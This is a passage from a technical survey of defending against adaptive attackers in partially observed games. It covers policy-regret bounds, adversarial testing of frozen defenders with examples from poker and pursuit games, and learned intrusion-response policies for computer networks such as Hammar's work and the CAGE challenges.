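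Games with many steps need further assumptions. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove two more negative results, which hold even when the defender sees the state and the attacker's moves. If the attacker's response rule can change between episodes, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length. If the rule is fixed but arbitrary, two nearly identical defender policies can provoke unrelated responses, so the defender may have to try every policy. With five states, ten steps and two actions, there are $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) deterministic policies that depend only on the state and the step.

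One approach obtains regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ by assuming that the attacker responds in the same way wherever the defender's policies agree. *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2025) extends this rate to a wide class of larger games.

### Three assumptions for partially observed games

Under three main assumptions, Arora's 2026 paper, which introduced the split between world and attacker described earlier, reaches the same $\sqrt{T}$ rate when the defender sees only part of the state.

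**Limited memory.** The attacker's policy in episode $t$ is a fixed function of the defender's last $m$ policies, including the current one. At the gate, $m = 2$. Once the defender has used the same policy for $m$ episodes in a row, the attacker's response stops changing.

**Smooth response.** This is the earlier assumption that small changes in the defender's policy cause only small changes in the attacker's. Formally, if $g$ is the attacker's distribution over actions after history $h^{\text{att}}$, then for any two sequences of $m$ defender policies $\pi$ and $\nu$,

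$$\lVert g(\cdot \mid h^{\text{att}}, \pi) - g(\cdot \mid h^{\text{att}}, \nu) \rVert_1 \le L \max_i \lVert S(\pi^i) - S(\nu^i) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $S(\pi^i)$ is the predicted distribution of the defender's next action given the attacker's history, and $L$ limits how sharply the attacker reacts. The prediction assumes a fixed reference policy for the attacker, because otherwise the definition would depend on the response it is meant to restrict.

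**Revealing observations.** A short window of $\kappa$ observations must be enough to detect any error in the defender's model of the world. This idea comes from *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022), which proves that a polynomial number of samples is then enough to learn a POMDP. Without this condition, learning can take exponentially many samples in the worst case.

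For a single observation, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) gives a simple test. Write the probability of each observation in each state as a matrix. Its smallest singular value, $\alpha$, must be above zero, so that two different mixtures of hidden states never produce the same distribution of observations. At the two doors, an alarm that is right 80% of the time has the matrix

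$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix},$$

for which $\alpha = 0.6$. If the alarm is right 55% of the time, $\alpha$ falls to 0.1, and at 50% it is zero. In the games with finite tables that Arora analyses, the guaranteed evidence per episode is proportional to $\alpha^2$ for a similar constant, so going from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces it by a factor of 36.

### One policy at a time

Arora's algorithm divides the episodes into epochs and uses one policy in each:

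1. Fit a model of the world and of the attacker's response to all the data kept so far.
2. Keep every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one.
3. Among these models, find the policy and model that together predict the highest return. This optimism makes the defender try policies that might turn out well.
4. Use the policy for $m-1$ warm-up episodes and discard the data, because the attacker is still adjusting.
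5. Use it for up to $2^e$ more episodes, where $e$ is the number of the epoch. Refit after each one, and end the epoch early if the chosen model now explains the data much worse than the best alternative.

The guard at the gate might start with a model in which the intruder never comes, and so choose to be lax. The attacks continue after one warm-up night, and within a few nights the data contradict the model. The epoch then ends, and the guard has a reason to try being strict.

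The split lets the defender carry over what it learns about the world from one epoch to the next. The long epochs limit the number of switches, each of which requires another warm-up.

The early-stopping test in step 5 is essential. Arora constructs a problem with slightly more than $\log_2 T$ options, one with an average reward of 3/4 and the rest with a reward of 1/2. An optimistic learner always prefers an untried option, because that option's reward might be as high as 7/8. Without the test, the learner can use a new bad option throughout each epoch, including a final epoch that covers a large share of the episodes, and its regret is at least $T/4$. In a simulation with 32,768 episodes, the average regret was 0.25 without the test and 0.10 with it.

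### The bounds

With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$, the algorithm's policy regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\, d_E\, T} + mH\log T,$$

ignoring other logarithmic factors and some constants of the problem.

- $T$ is the number of episodes and $H$ the number of steps in each. The reward per step lies between 0 and 1.
- $m$ is the attacker's memory. The second term is the cost of the scheduled warm-ups.
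- $\bar\beta_T$ reflects how much worse than the best model another model may fit and still stay under consideration. It grows with $H$, with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable models, and with $m$.
- $d_E$ is the *Eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a model can fit all past data and still be badly wrong about the next policy. Arora adds one such number for the world and one for the attacker.

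Four times as many episodes therefore bring about twice as much total regret, and the average per episode halves.

Arora also proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{d_E T}$. The proof uses $d$ options, one of which is better than the rest by about $\sqrt{d/T}$. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ trials of each option, so $T$ episodes are barely enough to find the best one, and a learner that misses it loses about $T\sqrt{d/T} = \sqrt{dT}$. The attacker in this proof has only one action and the observations reveal the state, so regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ is unavoidable even without a hidden or adaptive opponent.

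The two bounds depend in the same way on $T$ and on $d_E$ where it appears as a separate factor, but $\bar\beta_T$ can also grow with the number of options. In Arora's simulations, regret grew as $T^{0.53}$, which is close to the theory. It grew with $d$ as $d^{0.78}$, which is between the $\sqrt{d}$ of the lower bound and the $d$ that the upper bound implies for that problem.

The upper bound is useful only for very long runs. Total regret can never exceed $HT$, and the first term improves on that limit only when $T$ is larger than $\bar\beta_T d_E$. For a small game with five steps, four states, two actions and four observations for each player, and $\kappa = 1$, Arora's formulas give $d_E \approx 5{,}120$ and $\bar\beta_T \approx 2{,}400$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the attacker's own parameters. The bound therefore needs over 12 million episodes, which would take more than 33,000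 years at one episode a night.

The algorithm can do much better than this in practice. In Arora's last experiment, the learner repeatedly chose one of six fixed rules for recognising handwritten digits from very coarse observations. A simulated adversary remembered the last four rules chosen and showed more of the digits those rules got wrong. The table gives the policy regret after 16,384 episodes, measured in expected correct answers lost.

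| Learner | Policy regret | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with the early-stopping test | 207 | 1.3% |
| Best rule so far, with 10% random choices | 987 | 6% |
| Epochs without the test | 1,844 | 11% |
| Random rule every time | 4,097 | 25% |

The learner had only six policies to choose from. In general, step 3 requires solving a POMDP-like planning problem for many candidate models at once, and Arora leaves open how to do this efficiently.

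### Real attackers

**Hidden long-term plans.** The intruders Horák describes may stay in a network for years. If an episode is a day and the attacker remembers a year, each change of policy needs 364 days of warm-up. Arora extends the result to attackers whose memory fades by a factor $\gamma$ per episode, where each change needs a warm-up of about $\log(2T)/(1-\gamma)$ episodes. For $T = 10{,}000$, the warm-up is about 100 episodes if $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 1,000 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

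An attacker may also mislead the defender now to gain more later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies security games in which attackers plan ahead but value later gains less. Its remedy is for the defender to react late, in batches. With a discount factor of 0.9 per night, a gain 50 nights away is worth only 0.5% of its full value to the attacker, so there is little reason to mislead the defender. For a patient attacker with a discount factor of 0.999, the gain is still worth 95%, so the same delay achieves little.

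An intruder that buys a new tool may suddenly change its behaviour, even though the guard has changed nothing. This violates the assumption that the attacker responds to the guard by a fixed rule, and Arora leaves such attackers to future work.

A perfectly rational attacker can violate the smoothness assumption too. At the two doors without an alarm, the best-responding intruder switches from B to A as soon as the guard's probability of watching B passes 2/3, so no finite $L$ is large enough. Suppose instead that the intruder picks A with probability

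$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3q-2)/\tau}},$$

where $3q-2$ is the advantage of door A and a smaller $\tau$ means a sharper choice. Then $L = 3/(4\tau)$, which is 7.5 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 75 for $\tau = 0.01$.

An attacker that plays exact best responses need not be a problem in a zero-sum game where the defender sees the state. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that in such games, existing algorithms can approach the game's value with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the attacker does. An attacker that behaves erratically to keep the defender from learning is harder to handle. Nguyen-Tang and Arora defend their consistency assumption by arguing that a self-interested opponent gains nothing from erratic behaviour, but an intruder planning one large theft might accept small losses beforehand to stay unpredictable.

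**Uninformative sensors.** If an intruder can switch off logging, a compromised machine may look identical to a clean one, and then $\alpha = 0$. The condition is also hard to meet for attacks that haven't happened yet, because the defender can't learn the effect of a tool the intruder never uses, however much data it collects. Arora's reward also depends only on what the defender observes, so a theft that nobody notices adds nothing to the regret.

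### Harm while learning

Even when every assumption holds, low regret doesn't mean the defender is safe while it learns. The guard may have to suffer several attacks to learn what happens when it is lax. RHC-UCRL's bound on total violations has the same weakness, because it also lets the total grow as long as the average shrinks.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially rely on trying everything. They instead treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these probabilities. Suppose a learner adds a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 episodes. Its average regret of 0.01 looks low, and its total regret of 100 is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, but its chance of surviving all the episodes is $0.99^{10{,}000}$,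 or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the planned number of episodes grows.

One precaution is to let the algorithm choose only among policies that a shield allows. Arora's regret compares the defender with the best policy in a set the designer picks in advance, so it still applies to a smaller set. However, the defender gives up any reward the excluded policies would have earned.

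If nobody can say in advance which policies are safe, the defender can ask a human mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. Regret is measured against the mentor, so this result offers no protection against an attack that would also fool the mentor.

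## Testing a trained defender

Few of the trained defenders described so far have a proven limit on how much an attacker could harm them, and the proofs that exist rest on assumptions that may fail in use. Before anyone relies on a defender, someone should therefore attack it. The test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the defender.
2. State the class of attackers that the test covers.
3. Compute an exact best response if the game is small enough.
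4. If it isn't, train attackers against the frozen defender by reinforcement learning, with search where possible.
5. Give some attackers more information than a real attacker would have.
6. Vary the attackers' random seeds, aims and training budgets.
7. Report the worst result and how it changes with the budget.

If the tester ends up with an attacker $\hat\pi^{\text{att}}$ from the stated class, then

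$$L(\pi^{\text{def}}, \hat\pi^{\text{att}}) \le \bar L(\pi^{\text{def}}).$$

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. If an attack fails, untested attackers might still succeed. An upper bound requires an exact best response or a proof, such as those for HSVI and for shields.

### Fixing what the test covers

Freezing applies to everything that shapes the defender's actions, including its memory, any search and any shield. Random choices stay random, so a frozen guard still draws again each night. An attacker facing a frozen defender has a single-agent problem. If the defender keeps learning after deployment, the test result holds only for the version tested.

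The attacker class is the threat model plus what the attacker knows about the defender beforehand. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks assumptions about this knowledge by plausibility. An attacker who can read only the team's observations is more plausible than one who also sees the actions that followed, and one who has the network's parameters is less plausible still. The paper also reports effective attacks that use only observations, so an attacker with little knowledge may still be dangerous.

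### Exact and local best responses

For small games, Holeček and Lisý query the trained network at every information state and record its action probabilities. They then work backwards from the end of the game to find the attacker's best action at each of its own information states. The attacker must act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. Their agent trains inside a learned model of the game, but they compute the best response in the real game.

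An exact calculation, where possible, is also fast. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues took 30 microseconds to compute an exact best response to a policy stored as a table. Training an attacker took 150 seconds, five million times as long.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has over $10^{160}$ decision points, which rules out an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap substitute called *local best response*. The attacker knows the defender's policy but not its cards. It starts by treating all the defender's possible hands as equally likely, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of the defender's actions. It then looks one action ahead. If there is no bet to match, it values a bet of $a$ into a pot of $P$ at

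$$fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+a) - (1-w)a\right],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the defender folds, and $w$ is the attacker's probability of winning if the defender stays in and nobody bets again.

For example, suppose the pot is 100 and the attacker has a 45% chance of holding the better hand. Checking is worth 45. If a bet of 100 makes the defender fold 60% of the time, and the attacker has a 30% chance of winning when the defender calls, the bet is worth $60 + 0.4 \times (60 - 70) = 56$, so the attacker bets.

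This attacker follows the rules of the game, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on what the defender could lose. The table gives them in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in a 2016 competition for poker programs. A third program keeps full information about the cards but plans for only two bet sizes.

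| Attacker's options | Slumbot | Act1 | Full-card program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all four rounds | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Two bet sizes, last two rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Less than 24 milli-big-blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand separated the top three poker programs in their matches against each other. Every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested lost more than 3,180 per hand to its most damaging attacker, whereas a program that folded every hand would lose only 750.

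The results in the table also depend heavily on the attacker's settings. Against Slumbot, an attacker that could bet in every round won about a fifth as much as one that had to wait before betting, because the attacker looks only one action ahead and bet too early. The full-card program lost 2,403 to local best response with 56 bet sizes, although it looks safe in the first two rows. With two bet sizes, local best response lost 536 to the program, even though an exact best response with the same bets would have won 90.

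Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) report in *OpenHoldem* that local best response lost by about 336 to a hold'em program they had trained by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but they take it as a sign of low exploitability. That inference is weak, because the same kind of attacker lost by even more to the full-card program before exposing its weakness with more bet sizes.

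### Approximate exploitability

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rule with one that the attacker learns. *Approximate exploitability* is exploitability measured with this trained attacker instead of the exact best response. At each decision, the attacker samples hidden states from its exact belief given the defender's policy, then searches ahead from them. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the value of positions where the search stops. The attacker samples hidden states because searching from the true state would in effect let it see the defender's cards.

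The method was checked on policies whose exploitability could be calculated. The table gives the share of the true exploitability that each attacker found. The hold'em game is simplified and has about $4 \times 10^{13}$ information states.

| Game | Policy under test | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 93% | – |
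| Liar's Dice | Trained by ordinary reinforcement learning | 97% | – |
| Simplified hold'em | Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Simplified hold'em | Acts at random | 99% | 65% |

Local best response does well against the player who always calls because it assumes its opponent will always call. Beating the random player takes planning over several moves, which local best response doesn't do. Since both figures are lower bounds, a tester can run both attackers and keep the higher figure.

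In chess, the learned attacker beat a program trained for 50,000 steps but failed against every version trained for 100,000 or more. Those versions were not especially strong, and without search the network lost to the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it found a winning attack however much the target searched, although more search made the attack slower to find. But it won through a scoring quirk, in final positions that human players would have counted as wins for the target. A tester should therefore check how an attack succeeds before counting it as harm.

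Both methods have to calculate a belief over everything the defender might privately know. This is feasible when the private information is two playing cards, but not when it is a guard's camera footage from a whole night. An attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning only needs to play against the frozen defender many times. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains attackers this way against a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, with a separate attacker for each seat at the table. The attackers earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later ones.

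### Attackers who know too much

A tester usually has full access to the defender, which a real attacker may lack. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained 20 target agents in a two-player football simulator, then trained attackers against each one. Some attackers saw only the game, while others also saw the target's action probabilities, its estimate of how well it was doing, or the activations inside its network. Attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as those that saw only the game did after 50 million, and ended up stronger.

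Giving the test intruder extra information can also make a defender look worse than it is. At the two doors without an alarm, the guard who watches B with probability 2/3 loses at most 2/3 on average, even to an intruder who knows that probability. An intruder who also sees the result of each night's draw always picks the unwatched door, which doubles the average loss to 4/3. That figure is correct for an intruder who sees the draw, but it isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss against the class of intruders the tester meant to cover.

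The tester can give extra information only to the attacker's critic, so that the result still applies to the original class of attackers. If an attacker with extra information at run time also fails, that is stronger evidence of safety than an ordinary attacker's failure.

### Seeds, aims and budgets

Two attacker training runs that differ only in their random seed can find different weaknesses, or only one of them may find a weakness. If three attackers cause losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the defender's worst-case loss is at least 0.4, and the mean of 0.2 is of little interest.

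Picking the highest of many noisy results exaggerates the strongest attacker's success rate. Suppose 20 attackers each succeed 10% of the time, and the tester tries each one for 100 episodes. The highest measured success rate will be about 16%. The tester should therefore choose the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and measure its success rate again on a new set.

The tester should also train attackers with different aims. One might try to lower the defender's reward, another to raise its safety cost, and a third to raise the cost while keeping the reward normal. For each aim, the tester should record the damage at several training budgets. If the damage is still rising at the largest budget, the test stopped too early. A flat curve is more reassuring but not conclusive, since an attacker can break through late in training, as the original Go attacker did.

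### What a clean record proves

Suppose one attacker plays 3,000 independent episodes and causes no violation. If the true probability of a violation is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1% per episode. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and warn against calling a treatment harmless on that basis.

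For a guard, a failure rate of 0.1% a night would mean a 31% chance of at least one break-in over a year. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in the original 3,000 episodes would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The episodes must be independent. Replaying 30 recorded nights 100 times each does not amount to 3,000 episodes.

The bound also applies only to the attacker in the test. A guard who always watches door B will stop an intruder who tries B every night for 3,000 nights, but will never stop one who tries A. 3,000 clean episodes against each of 20 attackers give a bound of about 0.2% that holds for all 20 at once with 95% confidence, but they give no bound for an attacker that wasn't tested.

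### When the attacker also sees only part of the game

The test should include attackers with a poor view. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies teams of pursuers trying to catch faster evaders in two simple simulated worlds. The pursuers are the defenders and see everything. The attacker controls the evaders, which see only part of the game. In one world, each pursuer may be hidden at random or be out of range, and in the other, a forest hides whoever is inside it.

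The attacker, who controls the evader, knows how many pursuers there are and can practise against them, but has no access to their networks. SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of pursuers the evader might see at once, and the evader switches policies as that number changes. Some of these cases are rare and provide little training data, so the policies share experience.

Ma and colleagues tested five combinations of team sizes, averaging each result over 1,000 runs. Compared with their results against evaders that follow a simple rule, the pursuers' performance fell to 52% on average when sightings failed at random, 56% when range was limited and 59% with the forest. Training the attack took about 2.4% as long as training the pursuers.

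The next table shows one case, with three pursuers, two evaders and a 25% chance that each pursuer is hidden.

| Evaders | Share of episodes with a catch | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 90% | 12.6 |
| Trained by self-play | 92% | 14.3 |
| Trained against the frozen pursuers, one policy for all views | 78% | 7.8 |
| SUB-PLAY | 58% | 3.1 |

A tester who used only opponents from self-play would have found nothing wrong with these pursuers. The attack also worked when the evaders could not see the pursuers at all, with a catch in 64% of episodes, compared with 63% when the evaders could see all of them. SUB-PLAY's evaders did not lower the catch rate of pursuers that followed a simple rule, so the weakness was specific to the trained pursuers.

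Ma and colleagues then tried three defences. Five rounds of retraining against the attack did not stop it. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that simple retraining was a poor defence against a different attack. Fine-tuning the pursuers during deployment helped only a little, probably because their policies barely changed.

The third defence was an ensemble, in which the pursuers switch among several policies. If the attacker had trained against all of them, the ensemble changed the attack's effectiveness by no more than 0.3%. If it had trained against only a third of them, the attack became 13% less effective on average, with results ranging from a 43% reduction to a 10% increase. The benefit therefore comes from policies the attacker hasn't trained against, and it lasts only until the attacker does so. Ma and colleagues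 suggest replacing the policies regularly and making them more varied. A tester should report results both for an attacker with access to the whole ensemble and for one with partial access.

### Common errors

An undertrained attacker can make any defender look safe. One sign of a weak attacker is that it does worse when it has more options, as local best response did when it could bet in every round. The tester can check the attack by running it on a defender with a known weakness. If it can't beat a guard who never leaves door B, its failure against a better guard is no evidence that guard is safe. The tester can also shrink the game until an exact best response can be computed, then measure how much of that response's gain the attacker achieves.

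Head-to-head scores mislead in games without a strict ranking. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the 2016 competition but lost more to its worst attacker than Act1 did to its own. In limit hold'em, where exact exploitability is computable, *DeepStack* (2017) reports no discernible relationship between exploitability and head-to-head results. Yet head-to-head play is still the standard measure in large games, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. In its larger games, the benchmark *BluffJAX* (2026) scores agents against a fixed opponent that has trained by self-play for half as long. This compares learning algorithms fairly, but the opponent never learned to beat the agent it faces. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, and uses exact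 best responses instead. Signs that head-to-head scores are misleading include a new attacker that easily beats the top-ranked agent, or three agents that beat each other in a cycle.

A tester who watches only the reward can miss an attack. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained a simulated car to drive fast without breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary, then falsified its observations slightly. An attacker that aimed to raise the safety cost increased it from 0.16 to 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. An attacker that aimed only to raise the reward did just as much harm, through the same conflict between reward and safety that the MinMax Attack exploits in teams. An attacker designed to change the car's actions as much as possible, a standard way to cut reward, usually failed to raise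 the safety cost. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) also found that, in 9 of 12 test conditions, aiming at the safety constraint did more harm than aiming to change actions.

The fourth error is to test a defender on the attackers from its own training. When Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained their agents against the cost-raising attacker, the agents' safety cost under that attacker fell to 3 or less in all six tasks. Under the reward-raising attacker, which they had not trained against, their safety cost was more than four times as high in four of the six tasks. One of the older methods in BATPAL's cross-tests showed a larger gap. A large gap between results against familiar and new attackers means the defender has learned to beat particular opponents.

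### Reporting checklist

A test report should include:

- the exact version of the defender, including its memory, search and shield, and whether it will go on learning
- what the attackers may see, control, want and spend, and what they know about the defender
- whether each figure is an exact worst case, a proven bound or a lower bound from trained attackers
- each attacker's starting point, aim, seed, extra information and computing budget, next to the defender's own budget
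- the worst result, measured again on new episodes
- the damage at several attacker budgets, including the largest
- reward and safety cost, both with and without an attack
- the number of independent episodes and violations for each attacker, with the confidence bound
- how the same attacks did against a defender with a known weakness
- the attacks that failed, and how much training each one had

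## A worked case: defending a computer network

Intrusion response means deciding what to do when a network's monitoring suggests that someone has broken in, when a mistaken response would cut off legitimate users. Hammar and Stadler modelled one such problem as a game and ran tests on an emulated network. Hammar has since extended the work in several directions.

### The intrusion-response game

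The network has 31 devices behind a public gateway, which clients and attackers both use. Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, inspects the traffic and raises alerts of four priority levels. The game is a zero-sum one-sided POSG with three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. At each 30-second step, both players choose to *stop* or *continue*.

The attacker can stop twice. The first stop starts the intrusion and the second ends it. The defender can stop seven times, and each stop triggers the next measure on a fixed list:

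- Stop 1 revokes user certificates and recovers accounts that may be compromised.
- Stop 2 blocks the internet addresses that Snort has flagged.
- Stops 3 to 6 drop traffic that causes alerts, one priority level at a time.
- Stop 7 blocks the gateway, which ends any intrusion and all service to clients.

The attacker sees everything except the defender's current move. The defender sees one number per step, the total of that step's alerts weighted by priority. With $l$ stops left, its rewards are:

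| | Defender stops | Defender continues |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusion | $-2/l$ | 0 |
| Intrusion under way | $20/l$ | $-1$ |

The defender gets nothing if the attacker withdraws. An intrusion also has a $1/(2l)$ chance of failing at each step, where $l$ is the number of stops left. This chance rises from 7% with seven stops left to 50% with one.

### Why good policies have thresholds

Against a fixed attacker, everything the defender knows comes down to its number of remaining stops and its belief $b$ that an intrusion is under way. Looking one step ahead, stopping beats continuing when

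$$\frac{20b - 2(1-b)}{l} > -b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b > \frac{2}{22 + l}.$$

That is 6.9% with seven stops left and 8.7% with one. The optimal thresholds differ from these because they also account for the future, including the value of keeping a stop in reserve, but Hammar and Stadler prove that they have the same form. There are values $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_7$ such that a defender with $l$ stops left does best to stop whenever $b \ge \alpha_l$. The defender therefore needs at least as much evidence for a more drastic measure as for a milder one.

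The proof requires that the higher the alert total, the more probable it is during an intrusion relative to normal operation, so that more alerts never lower the belief that an intrusion is under way. Almost all pairs of alert levels in the measured data met this condition, so the theorem fits the emulated network closely but not exactly.

The attacker's best response also has thresholds, provided the defender becomes more likely to stop as its belief rises. The attacker starts an intrusion only when the defender is unlikely to stop, and withdraws when a stop becomes likely. The attacker can work out $b$ because it sees the same alerts as the defender. If the defender used one fixed threshold, the attacker could act whenever $b$ was just below it, so the defender may need to randomise at equilibrium.

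### Finding the thresholds

Thresholds reduce the defender's policy to seven numbers and the attacker's to 14. Threshold Fictitious Self-Play (T-FP), the algorithm that Hammar and Stadler built on this result, smooths each threshold $\alpha$ slightly so that small changes have measurable effects:

$$\Pr(\text{stop} \mid b) = \frac{1}{1 + \left[\dfrac{\alpha(1-b)}{(1-\alpha)\,b}\right]^{20}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the defender stops 2% of the time at a belief of 0.45 and 98% of the time at 0.55.

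To improve a set of thresholds $\theta$, T-FP nudges all of them at once by a small amount $c$ in random directions $\Delta$, where each $\Delta_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$. It simulates the game with the nudge and with its opposite, and estimates the slope for threshold $k$ as

$$\frac{J(\theta + c\Delta) - J(\theta - c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_k},$$

where $J$ is the player's simulated return. Each estimate takes two simulations, however many thresholds there are. After 50 such updates, the player adds the result to its store of past responses and plays their average, as in ordinary fictitious play.

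### Fitting the simulator to measured alerts

Building a simulator requires knowing how many alerts to expect with and without an intruder. Hammar and Stadler measured this on an emulated copy of the network, which runs real server software and Snort in software containers. About 20 simulated clients arrive per step. During an intrusion, the attacker runs commands drawn at random from a list of 25 scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits.

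They recorded 23,000 steps, equivalent to eight days, and fitted one probability distribution to the alert totals for normal operation and another to those for intrusions. Most totals in both cases were below 1,000, so a low total gives the defender little evidence about whether an intrusion is under way. Much larger totals were common only during intrusions.

### Results against an attacker that adapts

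Training took about five hours per run, and performance levelled off after roughly 100 of the 500 rounds. As the attacker learned, the learned policy improved while two fixed rules did steadily worse. One rule stops at any alert, and the other stops once Snort has dropped 100 packets. The learned policy blocked more of the attacker's traffic than either rule, and slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule.

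Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned policy and three against the Snort rule. They lasted almost no time against the rule that stops at any alert, but only because that rule had usually used all its stops before an intrusion began.

That rule's behaviour is more sensible in this game than it sounds. A defender that stops at each of the first seven steps loses at most about 5, whatever the attacker does, because the game ends when the gateway closes. An attacker can hold the defender to 0 or less by never attacking. The value of the game therefore lies between about −5 and 0. HSVI, the solver for one-sided POSGs, reached an error below 5 within an hour, but an error of that size barely narrows that range.

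The attacker in these tests adapts only its timing. Once inside, it always picks its actions at random from the same list, so the results do not cover an attacker that learns to use quieter commands.

### Learning with a wrong model

Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), extends the approach to larger networks by splitting the game into smaller ones. It also extends the approach to replicated services that have to keep running when some copies are compromised. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) is about operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

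All of this depends on a model that may be wrong. In 2017, security researchers first mistook the NotPetya malware for ransomware, and many organisations responded as if it were, although its purpose was destruction. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a method for defenders whose list of possible models may not include the true one.

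In the game, the hidden state is the number of compromised servers. The attacker can try to compromise one more, and the defender can recover them all, which causes a brief interruption. The defender keeps a *conjecture*, a probability distribution over candidate models, and updates it by Bayes' rule as alerts arrive. It chooses each action by *rollout*, which means simulating a few steps ahead in the conjectured model and assuming that it will follow a simple base policy after that.

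Hammar and colleagues prove that the conjectures converge to the candidates that fit the observations best, though even these can fit poorly. If every candidate is a kind of ransomware, for example, a defender facing NotPetya will settle on the ransomware that most resembles it. On a testbed with 64 virtual servers and ten kinds of long-running attack, the method blocked a larger share of attack attempts than Snort and let more client requests through.

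*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes an open-source platform that automates the whole cycle. The platform builds the emulated network, runs attacks on it, fits a simulator to the logs, trains a policy and tests it on the emulated network. An action that takes minutes on the emulated network takes milliseconds in the simulator. The experiments covered three problems with a fixed attacker, which are MDPs or POMDPs, and three with an adaptive attacker. Learned policies clearly beat static rules, such as blocking traffic when the estimated probability of an intrusion exceeds 75%. The learned policies did slightly worse on the emulated network than in the simulator.

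### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Many researchers train defenders in a shared simulator instead of building their own network. They usually use CybORG, from Australia's defence department, which is also the simulator for a series of competitions called the CAGE challenges. CAGE-2 has become a standard benchmark, and CAGE-4 extends the problem to a team of defenders.

The CAGE-2 network has 13 machines in three parts: a user subnet, an enterprise subnet and an operational subnet with a critical server. The attacker starts on a user machine and must move through the enterprise subnet to disrupt that server. At each step it can look for machines or services, exploit a service, gain higher privileges on a machine it has entered, or disrupt the server. The defender can analyse a machine, remove malicious software, restore the machine to a clean state or set up a decoy service. The defender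 has 145 possible actions, counting every choice of target.

The defender receives 52 bits, four per machine, that summarise the evidence so far, but it doesn't see which machines are compromised. Monitoring detects 95% of exploits. The score is a sum of penalties for compromised machines, for disruption of the critical server and for each restoration, so 0 is perfect. A score of −15 could come from losing user machines for a long time or from restoring machines too often.

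The competition used two scripted attackers. *B-line* knows part of the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the server. *Meander* takes over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. With a scripted attacker, the defender's problem is a POMDP, and *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) treats it as one. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) instead models network defence as a zero-sum POSG in which both sides may have a partial view.

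Cardiff University's winning entry fit the two scripted attackers closely. Its designers trained one policy for each attacker and added a rule for guessing which was present.

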